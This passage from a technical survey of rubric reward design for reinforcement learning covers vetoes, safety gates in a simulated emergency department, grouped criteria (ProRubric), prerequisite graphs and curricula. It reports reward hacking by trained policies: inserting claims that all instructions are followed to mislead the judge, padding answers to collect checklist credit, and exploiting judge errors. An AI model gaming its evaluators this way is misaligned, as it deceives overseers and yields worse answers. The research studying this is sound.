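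A veto can also be one-sided, so that it takes away credit but never adds any. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used this to train FLUX.2-dev, an image generator. Their reward combines a learned model of human preferences with rubric scores for following the prompt. After a first training stage they went through 205 failures and found two recurring tricks: images with garbled or unrequested text, and photorealistic images for prompts that asked for another style. They added a detector for each. If $z_i$ is an image's normalised preference score, and $v_i$ is 1 when a detector finds a violation, the adjusted score is

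$$\bar z_i = z_i - v_i\,\max(z_i, 0)$$

If an image contains garbled text, a preference score of 1.2 becomes 0, but a score of −0.8 stays at −0.8. Multiplying by zero would have raised the negative score to 0. The veto doesn't change the rubric scores, and an image gets no extra reward for avoiding a violation. Ban and colleagues also had a language model decide in advance which detectors apply to a prompt, because photorealism isn't a fault when the user wants a photograph.

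They compared this with adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward as another term. They used two preference models, the public PickScore and one they trained on about five million human votes. The figures are win rates in per cent against the original FLUX.2-dev, with Gemini-3.5-flash as the judge.

| Use of the detectors | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 58.1 |
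| Verdicts added to the reward | 52.6 | 41.9 |
| One-sided veto | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| One-sided veto on every prompt, relevant or not | 55.9 | 57.0 |

The veto did far better than the added term, and a second judge, GPT-5.4, gave the same ranking. But overall the veto did no better than training without detectors. The experiment shows that rewarding a policy for satisfying a detector can do serious damage, probably because the policy finds easy ways to get the reward. The veto did seem to change what the generator was good at. Judges credited 9 per cent of its wins to clean text, compared with 3 per cent without detectors, and averaging the parameters of the two trained models gave a better model than either. All these figures come from one random seed, and Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts on which they report results.

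A one-sided veto would be too lenient for the fever example. Starting from the advantages of the plain weighted sum, it would reduce C's 1.59 to 0 and leave the others at −0.86, −0.86 and 0.12. Ban and colleagues subtract the group's mean again after the veto. Here, that would give C 0.40 and the others −0.46, −0.46 and 0.52, so training would still encourage C, the unsafe answer. Removing the bonus for a violation is enough when the violation produced it, as with an image that looks impressive because it ignores the requested style, but C got its high score from good advice on other matters.

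### Safety gates

In medicine, a veto can express the view that good work cannot make up for a dangerous error. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) applies this principle in a simulated emergency department, where a language model agent looks up patients, places orders and arranges transfers by calling software tools. Each of the 195 tasks has about twelve criteria, usually including two or three that are safety-critical. An agent that violates any safety-critical criterion gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, its reward is the share of criteria it met. Dent reports that agents routinely met 10 of 11 criteria but scored 0 because the one they missed was safety-critical.

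Dent tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in this environment but did not train any models in it. Claude violated at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 34.0 per cent. On tasks with many steps, the agents typically met about half of the criteria but almost never passed the safety gate, because each extra step was another chance to fail it. These results show how the scoring rule behaves on models that are already trained, and are not evidence that training with it makes a model safer. Dent leaves the comparison of hard and soft gates to future work.

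Dent also warns against using the reward for training unchanged. Most HealthCraft tasks call for action, so Dent added ten in which the right decision is to hold back, for example by not giving a treatment. The agents met 92.9 per cent of the criteria on these tasks. Because the reward counts safety criteria in the share as well as in the gate, a policy could earn credit for avoiding a few well-known mistakes without learning to judge when restraint is right. A gate that gave no credit for compliance, like the one for images, would remove that credit.

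In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a penalty that affects only the rubric dimension where the violation occurs. They score four dimensions: which tools the agent uses, what it passes to them, what it tells the user, and whether it helps. Each dimension's score runs from −1 (no criterion met) to 1 (all met), and the reward is a weighted average of the four. If the agent violates a strict criterion, the whole dimension gets a penalty score.

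How much a strict violation lowers the reward depends on the weights, which vary with the type of task. For legitimate but risky requests, the weights are 2.5 for tool use, 2 for arguments, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness. If the penalty score is −1, an agent that uses a forbidden tool but does everything else perfectly gets (−2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 2.5)/8.5, or about 0.41. The same behavior gets 0 on harmful requests, where tool use has half of the total weight, and 0.78 on harmless ones. A strict violation therefore works like a veto only within its own dimension, and high scores in the other dimensions can still offset it.

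Loye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash with GRPO on 2,353 synthetic tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the average failure rate on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent, but its score for calling functions correctly also fell, from 83.7 to 79.5. Failure rates fell from 54.8 to 24.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B and from 37.1 to 28.2 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash. In their ablations, Loye and colleagues changed the dimensions' weights and removed dimensions one at a time, but they kept the strict penalty throughout, so its separate effect is unknown.

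One of their baselines provides indirect evidence. It multiplies a few yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent used only safe tools, so any failed check cancels the whole reward. This baseline reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate to 24.2 per cent and Qwen3-14B's to 26.4, close to the rubric's 24.8. GLM-4.7-Flash lost its ability to call tools in all three runs with this baseline, but not with the rubric reward. However, the baseline's checks were also fewer and cruder, and another coarse reward, a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from a guard model, caused the same collapse. The results therefore support finer feedback in general but provide little evidence about local penalties in particular.

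The value a veto assigns also matters, because it deters a violation only if it is lower than what the violating answer would have earned. In their setup, an agent that runs out of tokens gets −0.5 in place of its rubric score. Since rubric scores go down to −1, an agent heading for −0.8 would get a higher reward by rambling until it runs out.

### Rejecting the whole group

GRPO favours the best answers in a group even when all of them are bad. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* when they trained a model to revise paragraphs of scientific papers. Their reward measures how likely the model's reasoning makes a reference answer, and does not use a rubric. In some groups, no answer made any real revision, but their rewards still differed slightly. GRPO's normalisation magnified these differences, and eventually the model collapsed.

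Their remedy applies a rubric to the group of answers rather than to each answer. The reference copy of the policy writes a short list of essential yes-or-no criteria for the prompt, and the training program discards the group if it fails either of two checks. The coverage gate requires each criterion to be met by at least $\mu$ answers in the group. The consistency gate requires each of the top $\rho$ per cent of answers, ranked by reward, to meet at least $\nu$ per cent of the criteria. Xu and colleagues set $\mu=1$, $\rho=25$ and $\nu=60$. A discarded group produces no update, but the prompt stays in the training set, so the policy can try it again later.

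With $\mu=1$, the coverage gate discards a group when no answer meets some criterion. A veto on that criterion would have the same effect, because every reward in the group would be zero. The gate and the veto differ when only some answers fail the criterion. In the original fever group, with V and C1 to C4 as the criteria and the weighted sum as the ranking, at least one answer meets each criterion, so the group passes the coverage gate. The top quarter is answer C alone, which meets four of the five criteria, or 80 per cent, so the group also passes the consistency gate. Training would then use the original advantages and reinforce the unsafe medicine with an advantage of 1.59. Gates like these remove groups that are bad throughout, but they do not single out one bad answer among good ones.

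The ablation adds group rejection to an otherwise unchanged reward, so it isolates the effect of the gate well. On paragraph revision, the trained model's win rate against the original rose from 57.8 to 61.6 per cent, and on medical questions from 54.2 to 56.1. On a contract-reading task the gate made almost no difference (80.6 and 80.8), possibly because the answers are short structured records that are hard to write criteria for. Using rubric verdicts directly as the reward gave only 55.9 and 53.4 per cent on the first two tasks. The gate rejected a smaller share of groups as training went on. Xu and colleagues did not try a veto on single answers, so their results don't show which of the two works better.

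### Cancelling clean answers by mistake

All these methods depend on correct verdicts, and the more veto items a rubric has, the more often a clean answer (one that violates none of them) fails one by mistake. Suppose there are five veto items and the judge wrongly reports a violation of each in 4 per cent of clean answers, independently. A clean answer then passes all five with probability $0.96^5$, or 0.815, so 18.5 per cent of clean answers lose their reward. With ten items, about a third would. If the false alarms tend to fall on the same answers, the total is lower, but never below 4 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent with five independent items, each must have a false-alarm rate of at most about 1 per cent.

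In a weighted sum, a false alarm lowers an answer's score by one criterion's share of the total. Under a veto, it can cause a strong update when there should be none. Suppose all eight answers in a group are clean and would each earn 0.7, so every advantage should be zero. If the judge wrongly cancels the reward for one of them, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38. With the error rates above, about 80 per cent of such groups would contain at least one wrongly cancelled answer.

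Systematic errors by the judge do more harm than random ones. If a judge consistently mistakes a warning against a medicine for a recommendation, every answer with the warning scores zero, and the policy learns to leave the warning out.

Judges also miss violations. Dent compared a model's verdicts on 44 criteria with automatic checks of the log of the agent's actions. The two agreed on 76.1 per cent of 264 verdicts. In 46 of the 63 disagreements, the judge accepted an action although the log contained no successful tool call to match it. Five of the six disagreements on safety-critical criteria were false passes like these. Violations that the judge reliably misses would keep their full reward in training, so a policy could learn to produce more of them.

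The most direct remedy, where possible, is to replace the judge with a program. A simple query to the log can show whether an agent ordered an anticoagulant, and Dent recommends such checks wherever a criterion allows them. Loye and colleagues check every criterion by program except whether the agent refused the request, which they check with a small classifier. Programs can also make mistakes. When Dent fixed errors in HealthCraft's scoring program and applied it again to stored runs, 611 verdicts changed. A program could search the fever answers for names of medicines, but it would have trouble distinguishing advice to give a medicine from advice to avoid it.

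The other methods offer some precautions for criteria that need a judge. Xu and colleagues check that the reference answer meets each criterion before letting it reject anything, which catches requirements that a good answer would fail. Li and colleagues give the judge a reference answer when it decides whether to add a veto item. Ban and colleagues switch off detectors that do not fit the prompt. This raised the win rate from 55.9 to 63.5 per cent with their own preference model, but made almost no difference with PickScore.

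### Groups in which every answer scores zero

Even a veto that is always applied correctly can also leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If 95 per cent of the policy's answers to a prompt violate a veto item, the chance that all eight answers in a group do so is $0.95^8$, or about 66 per cent. Every reward in such a group is zero, so the group contributes nothing to training. The table gives the share of all-zero groups for other violation rates and group sizes.

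| Share of answers that violate a veto | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Most of the remaining groups train the policy only to respect the veto. At a violation rate of 95 per cent, another 28 per cent of groups of eight contain exactly one answer that respects it. Any positive reward for that answer, whether 0.1 or 1.0, gives it an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38, so the policy learns nothing about the other criteria. Those criteria affect the advantages only when at least two answers respect the veto, which happens in fewer than 6 per cent of groups. Training on HealthCraft's long tasks, where agents almost never pass the safety gate, would probably show the same pattern.

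Larger groups help, as the table shows, but every extra answer takes computing time to write and to judge. A graded penalty avoids the problem with less computing time. If a violation multiplies the reward by 0.2 instead of 0, answer C in the fever group gets 0.2 and an advantage of −1.54, almost as low as under the full veto. In a group where all the answers violate the same item, every reward shrinks by the same factor, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the advantages they would have had without any veto. The policy can then keep learning from the other criteria, but it is less clear that it should. The updates would favour the best of eight unacceptable answers without discouraging the fault they share, and the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw began with groups in which every answer was bad.

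A designer can also filter the prompts. Huang and colleagues have the original model answer each candidate prompt before training and keep only prompts with mid-range scores. This removes prompts that are too easy and those on which almost every answer scores badly. Xu and colleagues measure how much the answers to each prompt vary, using a measure based on their own reward, and keep the prompts with the most variation. This left between 12.5 and 18 per cent of the prompts in three datasets. Adding this filter to the rubric gate raised the win rate on paragraph revision from 61.6 to 63.7 per cent and the score on the contract task from 80.8 to 84.5.

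Filtering prompts on vetoed rewards would remove some of those from which the policy has most to learn. A prompt on which 95 per cent of answers break a safety rule usually produces groups with no variation in reward, so it would be among the first removed. Xu and colleagues had a milder version of this problem and put back about a tenth of the prompts their filter had removed, to keep some of the hard cases.

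## Criteria that count only together

In a weighted sum, each criterion is credited regardless of the others, while a violated veto item cancels the credit for all criteria. Some designs fall between these extremes and make the credit for one criterion depend on certain others.

### The all-or-nothing reward

If every criterion is a veto item, an answer earns 1 for meeting them all and 0 otherwise. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, used this reward to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model to follow instructions. Their benchmark, also called AdvancedIF, has 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by people. The rubrics average between six and ten criteria, depending on the category of prompt.

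Before training, the model met every criterion on 51.4 per cent of the benchmark's prompts. Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised this to 58.1 per cent, and training with a reward equal to the share of criteria met raised it to 53.6. An even mix of the two rewards scored 52.8 when its three category scores are averaged, though the paper prints an average of 55.7. At 52.8, the mix did slightly worse than the share-based reward alone, so the results do not show that performance rises steadily with strictness. The benchmark also gives credit only for meeting every criterion, which is what the all-or-nothing reward trains. On conversations with instructions carried over from earlier turns, the share-based reward scored 64.4 and the all-or-nothing reward 56.4. On complex single requests, the share-based reward scored 49.8, well below the untrained model's 60.7. He and colleagues call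 this comparison preliminary and give no spread across repeated runs.

The drawback of the all-or-nothing reward is a sparse signal. If a policy meets each of eight criteria independently with probability 0.9, then 43 per cent of its answers earn the reward. At a probability of 0.7, fewer than 6 per cent do, and about 62 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no rewarded answer. An answer that meets seven criteria gets the same zero as one that meets none. In the fever example, no answer meets C1 to C4 and also respects V, so the policy would learn nothing from the group. Llama 4 Maverick probably avoided the worst of this because it started strong. The signal would be sparser with a weaker policy or a longer rubric.

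An all-or-nothing reward also makes it easy to forbid a trick, because every criterion added to the rubric becomes a veto. In early experiments by He et al., the policy misled the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against answers that break off mid-sentence, and report that the problem disappeared.

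### Grouping criteria into dimensions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies the all-or-nothing rule to a few groups of criteria instead of the whole rubric. Its method, ProRubric, is modeled on clinical protocols, which have phases such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A doctor who gets one step of a phase wrong cannot make up for it by getting the other steps right.

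A language model groups the criteria once, before training. It reads a prompt and its checklist, typically 20 to 30 criteria, and sorts the criteria into two to five dimensions. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph describing what a good answer achieves and adds a failure clause, a condition under which the dimension fails regardless of what else the answer contains. A program then checks that every criterion belongs to exactly one dimension. During training, the judge reads these paragraphs and returns one verdict per dimension.

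One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four dimensions: recognising the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). The emergency dimension fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, does not recommend urgent medical evaluation or does not advise against eating and drinking.

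If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$. For a criterion with a negative weight, complying means avoiding the fault. The product describes the intended rule, but no program multiplies separate verdicts, because the judge decides on the whole dimension at once.

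The rule changes how much the policy gains from improving on one criterion. Suppose the criteria hold independently, criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$. The expected credit for a dimension is then its weight times the product of these probabilities, and the derivative with respect to one of them is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\tilde R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\ne i}p_j$$

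Suppose a dimension has four criteria, and three of them each hold independently with probability 0.5. When the criteria count only together, always meeting the fourth rather than never meeting it adds $0.5^3$, or one eighth, of the dimension's weight to the expected score. In a plain sum with equal weights, it would add a quarter regardless of the other three. If the other three each hold with probability 0.9, the gain when criteria count only together rises to 73 per cent of the dimension's weight. The two methods give the same gain when that probability is about 0.63. Below it, the policy gains less from an isolated improvement than it would under a sum, which discourages padding but also weakens the signal for a policy that is still learning the basics.

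The choice of groups matters a great deal. The table shows the fever answers under two plausible groupings. In both, the unsafe medicine is the failure clause of the first dimension.

| Dimensions | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care (5); thermometer, warning signs and feeding (5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Urgent care and warning signs (7); thermometer and feeding (3) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

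With the first grouping, all four answers tie, so the policy learns nothing from them. With the second, D scores clearly highest, but A scores below the unsafe answer C because A lists no warning signs, even though it correctly sends the parent to urgent care.

### What grouping changed in medical training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts, using eight answers per prompt and three runs for each reward. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the trained policies on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's example-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

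| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Additive reward | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Additive, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Additive, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Verbatim grouping | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Holistic scoring | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
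| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, no failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, a single dimension | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |

The additive reward raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. One test prompt is just "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the additive reward answered with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric policy met both in about half the length.

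The most informative comparison is verbatim grouping, which uses ProRubric's groups but leaves the wording of every criterion unchanged. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the additive reward lost, which is good evidence that part of the loss came from adding up the criteria one by one. Scoring the whole checklist holistically, without any grouping, did as well as ProRubric, which fits the earlier result of Gunjal and colleagues. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 29.5 for the additive reward, 45.8 for ProRubric and 47.6 for holistic scoring.

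The researchers tested other explanations for the fall in appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point, so verbosity alone does not explain the fall. They also tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting items and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, but this reweighting did not help either.

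A strong KL penalty ($\beta=0.04$), which holds the policy close to the untrained model, restored most of the appropriateness, but coverage rose by only 1.8 points. The researchers conclude that the penalty works by stopping the policy from learning. This may undervalue the penalty when it is combined with ProRubric. At $\beta=0.01$, ProRubric scored 30.5 on coverage and 48.0 on appropriateness with answers of 4,900 characters, which looks like a better compromise than any policy in the table. The additive reward with the same penalty scored 27.7 and 27.9.

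The benefit of grouping the criteria held up when a different model judged the answers, but the benefit of rewriting them may not have. GPT-5.6-luna, a model from another family, gave the additive policy 14.4 for appropriateness, ProRubric 20.3, holistic scoring 21.6, verbatim grouping 22.4 and the untrained model 33.7. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's dimensions, which could have favoured them in its own grading, though using another model's dimensions changed appropriateness by less than two points in one run. On answers that physicians had graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 score).

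### Editing answers before training

The researchers also looked for the problem without any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained policies do, and recorded how each reward changed. The figures are in hundredths of the full reward.

| Edit | Additive | Verbatim grouping | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
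| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the additive reward, an answer gains far more from mentioning an item than it loses by leaving out the most important advice. If the two effects add up, doing both raises the reward by 6.4 points. Under ProRubric the same two edits cancel out, which is an improvement but hardly discourages making them together. Deleting the key recommendation may lower the reward so little because many of the untrained answers had already failed the dimension that contains it and had no credit left to lose there. The needless test shows what failure clauses can add, since no criterion on the original checklists forbade it. After training, appropriateness was 2.3 points lower without the clauses, a difference about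 as large as the variation between runs.

This test is cheap, and a designer could run it on any rubric before paying for training.

### Aggregation or missing criteria?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and attributed it to rubrics that omit important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal to how scores are aggregated, though its results give some support to both explanations.

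The researchers also tried adding one criterion to every checklist, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the additive reward, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as large a gain as verbatim grouping produced. It rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with holistic scoring. The researchers do not count this criterion as part of their method, because it requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The result still matters to rubric designers. A missing criterion and a poor aggregation rule seem to be separate problems, and fixing both worked better than fixing either one alone.

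After ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, on a published set of good answers chosen by rubric score, Qwen3-4B also scored higher for appropriateness than the untrained model, at 66.3, and about the same as ProRubric for coverage. But its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points, whereas with ProRubric it barely changed.

### Science, dialogue and writing

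The other subjects had no physicians' criteria to hold out, so the researchers used four general ones: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only useful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. They trained a policy for each subject and tested it on 200 prompts. The table gives the average change from the untrained model over three runs.

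| Subject | Additive reward | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, verbatim grouping and holistic scoring did about as well as ProRubric. In science, they recovered at most 3.2 points in any run, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. The science rubrics require steps such as deriving a threshold energy, and simply naming an item earned nothing. With verbatim grouping, the judge has to check several such requirements in one verdict, which may be too much for it. Rewriting each criterion separately in ProRubric's style, but still adding up their scores, recovered about two points. Both the grouping and the rewriting therefore seem necessary in science.

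Writing improved even under the additive reward, and the researchers do not settle on a reason. Their rubrics differ between subjects in length, type and topic, so four subjects are too few to tell which difference matters.

ProRubric also does worse than the additive reward when a task calls for breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers the scientific literature, it scored 61.1 against 62.9. Its average across seven benchmarks was higher, at 46.9 against 45.6, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.4 points.

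### Where compensation persists

ProRubric is still a weighted sum of its dimensions. In the car-accident example, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency but satisfies the other three dimensions scores 174/233, or 0.75. The explanation of possible causes has twice the weight of the emergency, only because the checklist assigned more points to causes. Unrequested material can therefore still raise the reward, and answers from the model trained with ProRubric remained three times as long as the untrained model's.

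This probably explains why appropriateness also fell under ProRubric, though more slowly. In a separate set of runs, the additive policy's appropriateness score dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 training steps and ended at 23.8. The ProRubric policy's score was 50.3 after 50 steps and ended at 35.3. It is unclear whether the ProRubric policy gives better medical answers than the untrained model. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 33 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80 per cent, not counting ties and inconsistent decisions.

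Merging everything into a single dimension makes the reward all-or-nothing, which removes compensation completely. Appropriateness was no better (36.9) and coverage was lower. During training, every answer in about two thirds of the groups received the same reward, so the signal was again sparse.

ProRubric performed about equally well with four levels of credit per dimension as with two, so the results do not establish that credit must be binary. In all the better rewards, the judge considers several criteria together before giving any credit, and this may matter more than requiring all of them to hold.

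### Prerequisite graphs

Grouping treats all the criteria in a dimension alike, but often one criterion depends on another without the reverse being true. Credit for using evidence well makes little sense if the facts are wrong, whereas correct facts are worth something even without good use of evidence. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these dependencies as a graph. They call a reward or penalty "false credit" if it counts even though its condition isn't met.

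Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw arrows between the criteria of each rubric before training. A prerequisite arrow, weak or strong, means that the second criterion deserves less credit if the first fails. An activation arrow means that the second applies only if the first holds. For example, a penalty for omitting a caveat about medical uncertainty should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. The judge then scores each criterion separately, and a program adjusts the scores:

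$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in\mathrm{Pa}(i)}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria with an arrow into $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set $\lambda_{ji}$ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for activation. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with $\hat q_i$ in place of the verdicts.

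Suppose that urgent care is a strong prerequisite for the other three fever criteria. Answer B omits it, so it keeps only a fifth of its five points and drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Answer A stays at 0.5, so the two no longer tie. Answer C stays at 1.0 because nothing in this graph concerns the unsafe medicine. The reward changes gradually with the judge's confidence that an answer recommends urgent care. At 50 per cent confidence, the other criteria keep 60 per cent of their credit.

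Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, three times for each reward, and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. Hard gating uses the same graph but gives a criterion no credit if its condition fails.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the plain sum. The graphs for HealthBench have almost as many arrows as criteria, so one mistaken verdict can cancel several correct ones. Binary credit may have done no harm in ProRubric because the judge there makes one decision about a group of criteria, so errors on separate criteria do not multiply.

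The ablations suggest that the gain depends on which criteria the arrows connect. On the medical benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 with the plain sum, 55.8 with randomly rearranged arrows, 60.4 with the right arrows but no distinction between types, and 62.9 with the full method. Much of the benefit is available without a graph, so a designer who finds graphs too elaborate could start by writing each condition into the text of the criterion and using a plain sum. When Lv and colleagues did this, the average over both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the way to GEAR's 73.3.

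GEAR's reported 96.5 per cent cut in false credit follows almost directly from a formula built to suppress it. A check on 300 cases labelled by people is more useful. There, false credit fell from 0.082 to 0.010. GEAR still discarded 35 per cent of the legitimate credit, though hard gating discarded 77 per cent. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers to those from the plain sum in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that were not ties.

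The benchmarks in these experiments score answers with task rubrics, much as coverage does in the ProRubric study. Lv and colleagues did not test the policies on separate criteria like the physicians', where the additive reward made results worse. GEAR also depends on the model that draws the graph. Human annotators accepted 91.7 per cent of a sample of its arrows, but nobody counted the arrows it missed. The graph also cannot represent alternatives, such as a rubric that accepts either of two treatments.

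### Essential criteria first

A simpler method, RLR3 from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, labels each criterion essential or additional and calculates a weighted sum of them all. It then sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Additional criteria can therefore improve the reward only when the answer avoids both conditions.

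If urgent care and the ban on unsafe medicines are essential criteria in the fever example, answers A to D earn 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.7, the same as with two veto items. Once an answer meets the essential criteria, the additional criteria are summed, so they can compensate for one another.

Whether an essential criterion counts as met can depend on the other answers in the group, because RLR3 stretches the scores on each criterion within a group so that small differences count. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and one answer scores 0.92 on two essential criteria, while every other answer in the group scores 0.99 on both. The stretching turns each 0.92 into 0.5, and two partial scores close the gate. The same answer would have earned full marks on both criteria in a group where no other answer scored higher.

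The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, on three datasets, using either RLR3 or a reward that checks only the final answer. The model's average score over 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training. RLR3 raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the three datasets, and the answer-only reward raised it to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The researchers used these same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint for both methods. The two rewards differ in their criteria, stretching and gate, so the comparison cannot show how much the ranking of criteria contributed.

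RLR3 reduces the risk of wrong verdicts by using a program to check about 60 per cent of its criteria. The judge extracts a value from the answer, and the program compares it with the correct value. Without the program, the rate of undeserved credit on answers designed to fool the judge rose from 18.0 to 21.2 per cent. Errors still accumulate when criteria count together. The judge was right on 95.0 per cent of individual criteria, but answers had about three criteria on average, and it got every criterion right on only 87.3 per cent of answers.

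## Weight schedules fixed in advance

In most of the designs so far, the designer's weights stay the same throughout training. A weight schedule usually starts with one or a few criteria and adds others later.

### Why introduce criteria in sequence

One reason to start with a few simple criteria is to get a clear signal early. A policy that can't yet keep a story on its topic will rarely handle a theme with subtlety, so scoring its themes gives little help in choosing which stories to reinforce. A simple requirement that some stories meet and others miss does separate them. Long rubrics also dilute each criterion. With 13 equal weights, improving on one criterion raises the reward by at most a thirteenth, and chance differences on the other twelve can easily hide that.

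The other reason is that a policy can learn to exploit a fixed target. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write stories with a single criterion as the reward, such as plot coherence, and repeated this for several criteria. The stories kept improving on the rewarded criterion over 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. With a complete but fixed rubric, the training reward rose steadily, but the win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve.

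Their theoretical analysis considers two answers from the policy whose true quality differs by $\Delta$. If the judge prefers the better one with probability $q$, then choosing the judge's favourite instead of a random answer improves expected quality by

$$\text{gain}=\mathbb E\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\big]$$

For example, if the answers differ by 0.2 and the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. Under idealised assumptions, a small training update that rewards the judge's favourites improves the policy in proportion to this gain. The gain disappears if all the answers become equally good or the judge can no longer rank them, and turns negative if the policy finds answers that the judge overrates. A new criterion may then introduce differences that the judge can still rank correctly, so a schedule could help, though the formula doesn't guarantee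 that it will.

### Rubric Curriculum RL step by step

The method needs an ordered list of criteria and a judge, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. At each step the policy writes $G=8$ answers to a prompt. The judge compares them in pairs on each active criterion, and an answer's reward on that criterion is its win rate, the share of the other seven answers that it beats. With $k$ active criteria, the total reward of answer $i$ is

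$$R_i=\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\,\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y^{(m)}_{i\succ j},\qquad w_k=\tfrac12,\quad w_m=\tfrac{1}{2(k-1)}\ \text{for } m<k$$

where $y^{(m)}_{i\succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ on criterion $m$, and 0 otherwise. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the other half equally. When there is only one criterion, it gets all the weight.

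| Active criteria | Weight of the newest | Weight of each earlier one | First step in fiction | First step on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
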